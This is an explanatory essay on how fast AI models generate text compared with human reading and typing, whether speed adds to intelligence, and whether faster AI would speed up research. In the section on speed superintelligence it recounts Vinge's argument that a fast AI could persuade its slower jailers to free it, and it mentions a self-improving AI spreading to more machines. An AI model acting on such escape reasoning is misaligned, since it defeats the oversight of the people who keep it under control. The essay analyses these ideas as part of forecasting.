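People read and speak more slowly than any of these services generate text. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies found an average of 238 words per minute for English nonfiction, or about 5 tokens per second at three quarters of a word per token. Ordinary speech, at around 150 words per minute, is about 3 tokens per second. A rate of 50 tokens per second, which Erdil described as not far from human reading speed, is over nine times as fast.

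In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech tried to measure human speed more generally. They counted bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A skilled typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar results for video games, memory contests and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, and they consider it a mystery why human output is so much lower.

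The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain processes more than 10 bits per second. That figure counts deliberate choices, such as which key to press, and leaves out the constant adjustments that keep a body balanced and moving. The objection seems right about the brain as a whole. It matters less for a comparison with language models, which don't control a body, but it shows that the estimate depends on which human activity a researcher counts.

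Another way to estimate the speed of human thought in tokens is to count the brain's internal operations. Erdil uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain. A 2024 language model needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By this measure, today's models are slower than people. Forecasters sometimes assume a rate instead. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, implies about 10 tokens per second for a person.

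| Human yardstick | Tokens per second | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, or 10 bits per second | 2.7 | 20× faster | 280× faster |
| Speaking | 3.3 | 16× faster | 225× faster |
| Reading | 5.3 | 10× faster | 140× faster |
| Assumption in *AI 2027* | 10 | 5× faster | 75× faster |
| The brain's FLOP per second (Erdil) | 1,000–10,000 | 19–190× slower | 1.3–13× slower |

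None of these metrics measures thought. Typing and speech measure how quickly people can express a thought they may have had all at once, and much human thinking never becomes words. As one of Erdil's critics noted, the FLOP estimate instead counts operations inside the brain, and a more efficient process might produce the same thoughts with far fewer. A model uses roughly the same computation for a token that completes a common phrase as for one that determines an argument's conclusion, and a small model can produce worthless tokens very quickly.

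Some commenters suggested comparing how long a person and a machine take on tasks that both can do. By that measure, language models would usually be ten to a hundred times as fast as people. Erdil replied that a calculator would then count as a faster thinker than GPT-4, because it is faster at the few things it can do. Timing particular tasks is still the most useful comparison, as long as nobody applies the result to tasks the machine can't do, but it doesn't give a general rate for converting tokens into human thoughts.

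### Why a faster chip can give a slower answer

For any particular task, the time also depends on how much a model writes before it finishes. OpenAI estimated task times for Codex-Spark by adding four parts:

time = output tokens ÷ output speed + input tokens ÷ reading speed + time running tools + network delays

Suppose an older model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at 54 tokens per second, which takes about 19 seconds. A newer model runs at 750 tokens per second but reasons for 20,000 tokens before it answers, which takes 27 seconds. The user waits longer even though the hardware is almost 14 times as fast. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 give up speed for better answers, though most developers let users choose shorter, quicker reasoning.

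A test published by Cerebras shows a milder form of this effect. According to tbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and was about equally accurate. Cerebras rates Ultrafast as 11 times as fast as Fable 5, but Sol finished the test only 7 times as fast. Sol may have written about 1.6 times as many tokens per question as Fable 5, or it may have lost time on something other than writing. Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the test itself, so the figures probably show Ultrafast at its best.

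Time spent running tools reduces the gain further. If a programming task requires writing 20,000 tokens and running tests for 200 seconds, a model that writes 54 tokens per second finishes in about 570 seconds. A model that writes 750 tokens per second, about 14 times as fast, finishes in 227 seconds, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

### Sixty-four copies on one project

The 2026 rewrite of Bun looks at first like an example of very fast thought. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and was written in over half a million lines of a language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and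 owns Bun.

He ran about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, at most four at once, with 16 copies of the model in each. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth fixed them. Altogether the copies wrote 690 million tokens, and the project would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

That output averages 726 tokens per second, close to the speed of Ultrafast. If all 64 copies ran the whole time, each averaged only 11 tokens per second, well below the standard speed of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies must have spent much of their time reading, waiting for tests and tools, or not running at all. A single copy writing continuously at 68 tokens per second would have taken almost four months to produce the same text.

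The comparison with engineers also suggests that the gain came from the number of copies rather than the speed of each one. Three engineers work about 5,500 hours in a year, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days work almost 17,000. If Sumner's estimate is right, each copy achieved about a third as much per hour as an engineer. The true figure is higher if fewer copies were usually running, but they would have to have been idle two-thirds of the time to match an engineer's hourly output. Each copy wrote code much faster than a person can, but checking and repairs offset most of that advantage.

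Sumner could divide the work among many copies. Bun had 1,448 files to translate, the old version showed what each should do, and existing tests could check the result. But the stages had to follow one another. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days and fixing the errors that kept it from compiling took about 12 hours. Sumner could start the program and run its tests only after that, and cutting the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 took two more days.

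Several delays had nothing to do with how fast the model wrote. Early on, copies of the model working in the same folder interfered with one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had to change their instructions. A single slow search could freeze the computer's disk for minutes, and some tests took over a minute each.

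## Whether a faster mind is a more capable one

A machine that reasons hundreds of times faster than today's models would finish its work sooner, but it might not be able to do anything that a slower copy couldn't do with more time. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much speed adds to a mind's abilities, partly because they mean different things by intelligence.

### A dog at high speed

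Vinge thought that not every mind would become much more capable through speed alone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster clock. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. He clearly expected that it wouldn't, but allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

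Vinge still thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous, and he used it to argue that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. If your jailers thought a million times slower than you, he wrote, you could surely come up with advice over a few years that would lead them to free you. At that ratio, five years of your time is less than three minutes of theirs. So Vinge thought speed would add a lot to a human mind's abilities but almost nothing to a dog's.

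The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possibilities further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he describes three kinds:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at jobs that divide into parallel parts, as much of the Bun translation did.
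- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

Bostrom thinks that each kind would be better than the others at some tasks, but that each could eventually lead to the other two. For example, a fast human-like mind might use its extra time to design a mind of higher quality. Speed would then be very valuable to a mind that can already do such design work, but it wouldn't help the dog, which can't.

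The reading group's summary also suggests that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, because it can do the parts of a job one after another. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A group has an advantage when its members know different things.

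### Whether speed is part of intelligence

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguishes a *speed explosion*, in which faster machines design still faster ones, from an *intelligence explosion*, in which more intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. He calls the two logically independent, since either could happen without the other. He assumes that a gain in speed with no other relevant change doesn't count as a gain in intelligence.

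He also describes how gains in speed and intelligence might combine. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations would take just under four calendar years, and the last machine would be about 1,000 times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behavior, to set aside disputes about whether machines really understand anything. This is hard to reconcile with leaving speed out, because some behavior, such as braking to avoid a collision, is only useful if it happens in time.

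The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Fast Thinking* (1987), calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is changing around it in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice, however complex its brain. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, because a reaction that takes a person a fifth of a second would take the beer-can machine more than two days.

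Dennett was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program could never by itself give a machine a mind. Dennett thought that the right program could produce a mind, but that perhaps only a living brain could run it fast enough. He compared this to a missile defense program that makes no mistakes but runs a thousand times too slowly to hit a missile.

Only relative speed matters in Dennett's argument. He says that if events around us unfolded a hundred times more slowly, our minds could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. His argument therefore shows that a mind has to keep up with its surroundings, but not that getting further ahead of them makes it more intelligent.

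In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) starts with a simulated world whose inhabitants and surroundings all speed up equally. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. If only the surroundings speed up, a mind gets more information before each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it has fewer new observations to think about. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can conclude from a fixed amount of information.

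He agrees with Chalmers that more speed isn't necessarily more intelligence, and observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he points out that many AI programs make better decisions when they have more computing power, so he finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

Much of this disagreement is about words. Chalmers wants a term for how good a mind's reasoning is, and Dennett wants one for how well it copes with the world. A forecaster can avoid choosing between them by asking which tasks a system could do only if it ran faster.

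### Twenty poodles and a program

In *Genius dogs*, a playful message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) describes a way to get human insight out of fast dogs. He starts from the fact that a person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computer program by hand. If a superintelligence is a program, a person whose mind ran fast enough could carry out its steps.

Dogs could do the same with some training. Bostrom would teach twenty poodles to press with a paw in response to colored lights, so that each press carries out one step of a very simple computer. He would then copy their brains into an enormous machine and run them at high speed. When some dogs got bored and made mistakes, the majority's answer would count. The program could be a general learning method or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

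The dogs would have to be very fast to do this. Suppose each press completed one arithmetic operation, which is generous, and the dogs together managed one press per second. Using Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, they would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of human thought. In the thousand years that Vinge gave his dog, they would reproduce about 30 microseconds of it.

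The poodles could produce brilliant work only if someone had given them a brilliant program, and no dog would understand any of it. The essayist Gwern makes a similar point in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and someone would have had to set the ant up to use them.

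Vinge's dog argument shows that speed isn't enough for every mind, but speed can still add ability. A dog that thought faster would catch a ball that a slower one missed, because it already knows how to catch. A person with a thousand extra years could study, keep notes and correct mistakes, which dogs do little of. Speed helps if extra steps bring a mind closer to an answer, which depends on both the problem and the mind.

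### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. That growth also determines how much larger a problem a faster machine can solve in the same time:

| Task | Steps | Largest problem with a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading through a list | *n* | 1,000 times as large |
| Comparing every pair of items in a list | *n*² | about 32 times as large |
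| Multiplying two square grids of numbers in the usual way | *n*³ | 10 times as large |
| Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices | 2ⁿ | about 10 more choices |
| Searching where the answer can't be found | endless | no gain |

The fourth row is the discouraging one because each additional choice doubles the number of combinations, and a thousandfold speed-up covers only about ten doublings. A machine that could check every combination of 40 choices overnight could check every combination of 50 after the speed-up. If the real problem has 200 choices, neither machine could finish.

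The benefit of speed varies more when a mind has to guess. Suppose a mind has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each independent attempt, and can recognize a correct proof when it sees one. A thousand attempts would raise its chance of success from 0.1% to 63%. If its chance per attempt is one in a billion, a thousand attempts raise it to only one in a million. If it lacks a concept that the proof requires and can't invent it, as with the dog, its chance stays at zero. A mind that can't tell good proofs from bad ones also gains little, because it won't know which attempt to keep.

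A modest speed-up can be decisive when there is a deadline. A program that takes a week to predict tomorrow's weather is useless, but the same program running ten times faster produces a useful forecast. In Dennett's view, this kind of speed determines whether something has a mind in practice. Once the forecast arrives in time, further speed adds much less unless forecasters use it to run a more detailed model.

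Other tasks have a limit beyond which performance can't improve. Hutter's simplest example is tic-tac-toe, where a player who never loses can't improve by thinking faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer can calculate it, so better play remains possible. A chess position allows about 35 moves on average, so a program that examined every line of play could look only about two moves further ahead with a thousandfold speed-up. But the extra depth is a large advantage over an opponent without it, and an eightfold faster processor raised the rating of an older version of Stockfish by 189 Elo points.

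### Do hard problems limit fast minds?

Some writers take the steep growth in difficulty as evidence that even very powerful AI would have modest effects. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, so progress would slow down instead of exploding.

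Gwern replies that the calculation can't be literally right, since the AI could produce a mind 100% as intelligent as itself by making a copy. Naam's model makes more sense as a claim that each gain in intelligence requires more computing than the last. Gwern accepts that this may be true, but thinks Naam is wrong to hold computing power fixed, since a capable AI could acquire more.

Gwern spends most of his essay arguing that the theory of difficult problems is a weaker guide to practical ability than people assume. Its most discouraging results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which people seldom need. The "traveling salesman" problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem that soon becomes hopeless as it grows. But researchers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within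 0.05% of the shortest length. Shipping companies routinely solve smaller versions.

Changing a problem can also make it easier to solve. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if its owner paints guide lines on the floor. Two machines that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ in speed by several powers of ten, because complexity theory's measure of that growth deliberately leaves out constant factors.

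Gwern's other main reply is that a small advantage on a task can have large consequences. In 2016, the best chess program had an Elo rating of about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. With that difference, the program would be expected to score 94% of the points in a single game. If no games were drawn, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. An advantage accumulates in a similar way for an investor who earns one percentage point more than rivals every year.

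These replies undermine the claim that hard problems make powerful AI unimportant, but only some of them show that speed in particular matters. A mind that runs faster gets the constant factor and the accumulated small advantages. It doesn't automatically get the clever approximation or the idea of painting lines on the floor, because someone has to think of those first. Gwern's comparison of animal brains has the same limitation. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and have changed the world far more than 113 times as much, but evolution also changed how those neurons were connected, which Vinge would call rewiring.

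### Letting a language model think longer

Developers can measure how much extra reasoning improves a model's answers by letting the same model reason for different lengths of time. A chip that runs the model twice as fast lets it write twice as much in the same time, so a curve of accuracy against reasoning length also shows how much more capable the extra speed could make the model.

"Learning to Reason with LLMs" (2024), in which OpenAI introduced o1, contains the best-known early curve of accuracy against the compute a model uses for thinking. OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount but required twice as much extra compute as the doubling before.

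OpenAI also had o1 try each problem many times. The model got 74% right with one attempt, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a second program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. These attempts can run in parallel, so a company could get the same gains by adding slow chips.

The older GPT-4o got only 12% right. OpenAI had trained o1, but not GPT-4o, to use long reasoning by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers. Much of the benefit of thinking longer depended on this change to the model.

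Additional reasoning steps only help while a model still has something new to try, so its accuracy can level off well before it gets everything right. In "s1: Simple test-time scaling" (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues kept a model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to answer. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, but the gains had leveled off by about the sixth "Wait", and doing this too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

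Longer tasks leave more room for extra tokens to help. In "Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios" (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave seven models different token budgets to attack a simulated company network, which took 32 steps to break into completely. Progress again rose with the logarithm of the budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and progress had not levelled off at 100 million.

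Better models made a larger difference in the same test. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. If every tenfold increase in tokens added one step, or 59% of GPT-4o's starting score, GPT-4o would need about 100 million times as many tokens to catch up. That figure is only a rough illustration, because the trend wouldn't hold over such a large range. But the fastest service on sale in 2026 is only about 14 times as fast as the standard one, little more than a single tenfold increase.

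### Training a better model or running it longer

A developer who wants better answers can train the model more or let it think longer before answering. Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games" (2021), using programs that play the board game Hex. Each program had a trained neural network and searched through possible moves. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute during the game.

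Whether more training or longer thinking is the better choice depends on how much the model will be used, because a developer pays for training once but for thinking every time. Suppose a model cost $10 million to train and its owner expects to spend $1 million running it. At Jones's rate, ten times the training would cost another $90 million, while thinking 15 times as long would cost another $14 million. If the owner instead expects to spend $100 million running the model, longer thinking would cost another $1.4 billion, and more training would be much cheaper.

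Cunningham and colleagues use a similar trade to estimate how much research AI systems can do:

effective AI labor = *C*^γ × *K*

*K* is the compute spent on running the models and *C* is their capability. The exponent γ sets how much a better model counts relative to more compute. Capability is derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the combined benchmark score of Ho and colleagues (2025). Each point on the index multiplies *C* by about 2.72.

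Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which means that one more point of capability is worth 16 to 35% more compute for running the model. They also estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. By these figures, ten times the training compute is worth about 9 to 90 times the compute for running the model. Jones's factor of 15 falls within that range.

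Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of γ is out of date. It also combines results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. The 2023 study came out before o1, when developers had not yet trained models to reason at length. If newer models make better use of extra thinking, running them longer is more valuable relative to training, and γ should be lower.

The formula also has no threshold below which a model is unable to do the work. With γ at 0.3, a model 30 points behind another could match it if it ran on about 8,000 times as much compute. By the same logic, Vinge's dog would catch up with a person if it had long enough to think. The formula doesn't distinguish one fast model from many slow copies either, since both can use the same *K*.

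An experiment by Charlie Snell and colleagues suggests where such a formula fails. In "Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" (2024), they gave a small model extra compute for answering mathematics questions and compared it with a model about 14 times as large. On questions the small model could sometimes answer, the extra compute could help it outperform the larger model. On the hardest questions, the extra compute helped very little, and training a larger model worked better.

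Developers can use a faster chip to run the same model faster or to run a larger model at the same speed. They seem to have used much of their better hardware for larger models, which would help explain why standard token rates have barely changed since early 2024.

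## Whether faster thinking speeds up research

Even if a machine could do research and faster chips sped up its thinking, its discoveries might not arrive much sooner. In his 1996 argument, Yudkowsky assumes that they would, and that some of the discoveries would be faster chips, so that the machines would keep speeding themselves up.

### Two years, one year, six months

In the essay that Papworth quotes, the engineers are programs running on the chips they design, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own time. The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

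2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never exceeds four years, so computing speed would become infinite at the four-year mark. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restates the series with doublings every 18 months, which reduces the total to three years.

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes the infinite-speed scenario as unrealistic and uses it only to show what a strong feedback loop looks like. It also shows how setbacks would affect such a loop. If chip designers running 1,000 times as fast got stuck on a problem that took ten years of work at normal speed, they would solve it in under four days.

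The series depends on what Moore's law is really about. Human engineers have always thought at the same speed, so two calendar years have always meant two years of work, and the historical record can't show which of the two matters. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had the power of a billion brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought they should beat the trend, because chips improve when engineers do the work, however often the Earth goes around the Sun. He seems right about that, but the series needs three further assumptions:

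- The engineers' thinking speeds up as much as the chips do.
- Each doubling takes as much work as the last.
- The work never has to wait for anything in the physical world.

### Chips that barely speed up the engineers

Clock rates have hardly risen since 2004, and standard language models in 2026 generate text about as fast as those of early 2024. If the engineers' speed doesn't change, every doubling takes two calendar years, and progress doesn't accelerate from one doubling to the next.

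Yudkowsky's 2008 post avoids this problem by assuming that the engineers are simulated human brains. A brain does so much in parallel, he argues, that a simulation of one would run faster on chips with more transistors even if the clock rate stayed the same. Extra transistors would stop helping once the machine simulated every part of the brain at once. Language models reach a similar limit early. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, eight times as many chips made it only about 2.3 times as fast. That rate can't hold for every further doubling, because at least 2.9 milliseconds of delay per token would remain however many chips the operator added. If it did hold, the sum would still be finite, at about eight years.

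By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected hardware speed to matter much. He noted that new chip factories had done little to increase step-by-step processing speed since 2004. He also thought that an AI trying to improve itself would rewrite its algorithms or spread to more of the existing machines before waiting for new factories.

Engineers who only use faster computers would gain much less than engineers whose minds run on them. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers could work on ten-year-old computers and take perhaps 19 months per doubling instead of 18. A commenter objected that nobody could test a modern chip design without simulating it on modern computers. Moravec's account of how workstations sped up computer design in the 1980s also suggests that tools matter more than Yudkowsky guessed.

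### More work for each doubling

Chips have become harder to improve. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Semiconductor companies kept Moore's law going by hiring more people and spending more money.

This looks like a serious problem for the series, but it turns out to be a small one. If each doubling takes *g* times as much work as the one before, the total time is

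4 ÷ (2 − *g*) years

as long as *g* is less than 2. An 18-fold increase over 43 years, with one doubling every two years, works out to about 14% more work for each doubling than for the last. With *g* at 1.14, the series sums to about 4.7 years instead of 4.

Each doubling would have to take twice as much work as the one before to cancel the gain from faster engineers and keep the doubling time at two calendar years. Over the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, the work per doubling would have had to grow about three-million-fold, but it grew only 18-fold. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if difficulty had been rising smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers couldn't have sustained Moore's law either.

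Moravec found a similar boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that the world's knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and tried different rules for how much computing power a given amount of knowledge provides. Progress became infinite in a finite time when computing power rose exponentially with knowledge, and also when it rose much more slowly than that. Progress slowed to exponential growth only when computing power was proportional to knowledge, so that doubling computing power required doubling everything people knew.

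The 14% may be too low for the future. Research may have become harder since 2014, and the cost per transistor stopped falling before then. Bloom and colleagues also counted researchers by dividing research budgets by wages, so part of the 18-fold increase may reflect expensive equipment, which engineers can't replace by thinking faster.

Another objection is that a thinker who runs twice as fast may not be twice as productive. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computers and chess algorithms improved exponentially. If each doubling of speed added the same amount to the engineers' output, successive doublings would take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on. That sum has no upper limit, so speed would never become infinite, but ten doublings would take only about 5.9 years instead of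 20.

### Waiting for experiments

In his 2008 essay "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, criticized the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argued that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading everything already published and thinking about it. Someone has to run experiments, and cells and patients take as long to respond to a treatment as they always have.

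Yudkowsky accepts that equipment limits research in some fields. Physicists and astronomers compete for every minute on particle accelerators and space telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their work. Mathematicians are at the other extreme, because they hardly need equipment. For the fields in between, he points out that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that people limit the pace of the work more than instruments do.

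That evidence is clever, but some experiments, such as growing cells in an incubator, continue after the researchers go home. It also comes from laboratories whose researchers think at human speed. If they thought a hundred times faster, their instruments would soon limit how fast they could work. Yudkowsky replies that laboratories would then have a stronger reason than ever before to build faster instruments. He concedes that building instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm.

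Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. The computer designer Gene Amdahl introduced the argument in 1967, for machines with many processors. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a hard upper bound on the gains from working in parallel, but the same arithmetic applies whenever only part of a job speeds up. If thinking takes up a share *p* of research time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

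speed-up of research = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the 60 days shrink to 6 and the project takes 46 days, so research runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even if thinking were instant, the project would still take 40 days, so research would run 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of research time spent thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 1,000× faster | Instant thinking |
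|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |

Any fixed wait also keeps chip speed in Yudkowsky's series from reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose that of the original two years, 18 months are thinking and six months are manufacturing that nobody can hurry. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months, and so on. After just over four years, when the original series has reached infinity, these chips are eight times as fast as at the start. The doubling time approaches six months, so the pace levels off at four times that of Moore's law.

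Researchers who think faster would probably change their mix of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who replied to Amdahl that people with more computing power tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A fast-thinking biologist might spend what feels like a year planning each experiment and learn more from it. The speed-ups in the table would then be too low, though experiments would still take as long as before.

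Many experiments in AI research are computations, so faster chips could shorten both the thinking and the wait for results. This makes AI research one of the better candidates for Yudkowsky's loop. But a chip that generates successive tokens faster won't necessarily shorten a training run, which depends more on total throughput.

### Why many copies don't replace one fast thinker

Companies find it much easier to buy more chips than to make one model think a hundred times faster, so they might run a hundred copies instead. A hundred copies do as much thinking per day as one copy running a hundred times as fast, but they can't produce the same results if each idea depends on the one before. Yudkowsky observes that Intel could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers but didn't, presumably because it didn't expect that to make new generations of chips arrive twice as fast.

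In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by majority vote. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars helped to coordinate them. Yudkowsky writes that the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but said he had never worked so hard on a game. Most of the voters were much weaker than he was, so the game doesn't show how 5,000 copies of Kasparov would have done.

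Larger groups also spend more time coordinating. The software engineer Fred Brooks pointed out in 1975 that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of a team's size. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a hundred people make 4,950.

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that forecasts of automated research have mostly ignored this problem. Two factories with the same equipment make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery are worth no more than one team, because an idea needs discovering only once. Adding researchers therefore helps only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

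In the usual economic models, which allow for some duplication of effort, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of them could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

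He calls whatever lets more researchers work at once *parallelization technology*. It could be an accurate simulator that lets a thousand teams test changes to the factory at the same time, or software that coordinates a group of AI agents. Research then moves at the pace of whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast those means improve:

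| Parallelization technology improves | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| at least as fast as the supply of researchers | an explosion, as in the usual models |
| faster than technology in general, but slower than the supply of researchers | a slower explosion |
| only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | possibly faster growth, but no endless acceleration |

Unlike human researchers, new copies of an AI can start with everything the other copies know and share their notes instantly, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

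Trammell argues that more chips let a company run more experiments at once, but that each experiment contains steps that have to wait for earlier ones. He names faster chips as a way to finish those steps sooner. Faster thinking likewise speeds up work on ideas that build on earlier ones. Nobody has measured how much AI research depends on such sequences. Trammell proposes giving a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun to larger and larger groups of AI agents to find the size at which adding more stops helping.

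Some problems may be beyond any number of copies for a different reason. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that in standard models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks only people can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and *capability* is the share of tasks it can do.

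Faster or cheaper thinking raises efficiency, and the tasks that remain human then hold everything up, much as experiments do in Amdahl's law. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the most that unlimited AI labor could multiply research output by is

(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

σ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because the same compute would have to cover more tasks. In this model, AI progress can keep accelerating only if capability and compute both increase fast enough.

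Compute for experiments could set another limit. Whitfill and Wu could not determine how well researchers can make up for a shortage of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that if researchers and compute substitute for each other fairly poorly, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers with today's compute would speed up software progress about 30 times at most. That would still be an enormous change, since a year of progress would take less than two weeks.

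### When progress would keep accelerating

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts a one-time speed-up before any self-sustaining acceleration. Soon after AI can do all of the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether each improvement helps researchers enough to outweigh the effort needed for the next one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the dividing line at a return of one. If 1% more research effort yields more than 1% more research output, growth could become explosive, and if it yields less, progress gradually slows.

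Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that companies could measure. AI progress would keep accelerating, without any additional compute or people, if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% of growth in research effort.
- *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *c* is the number of points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.72 times as efficient.

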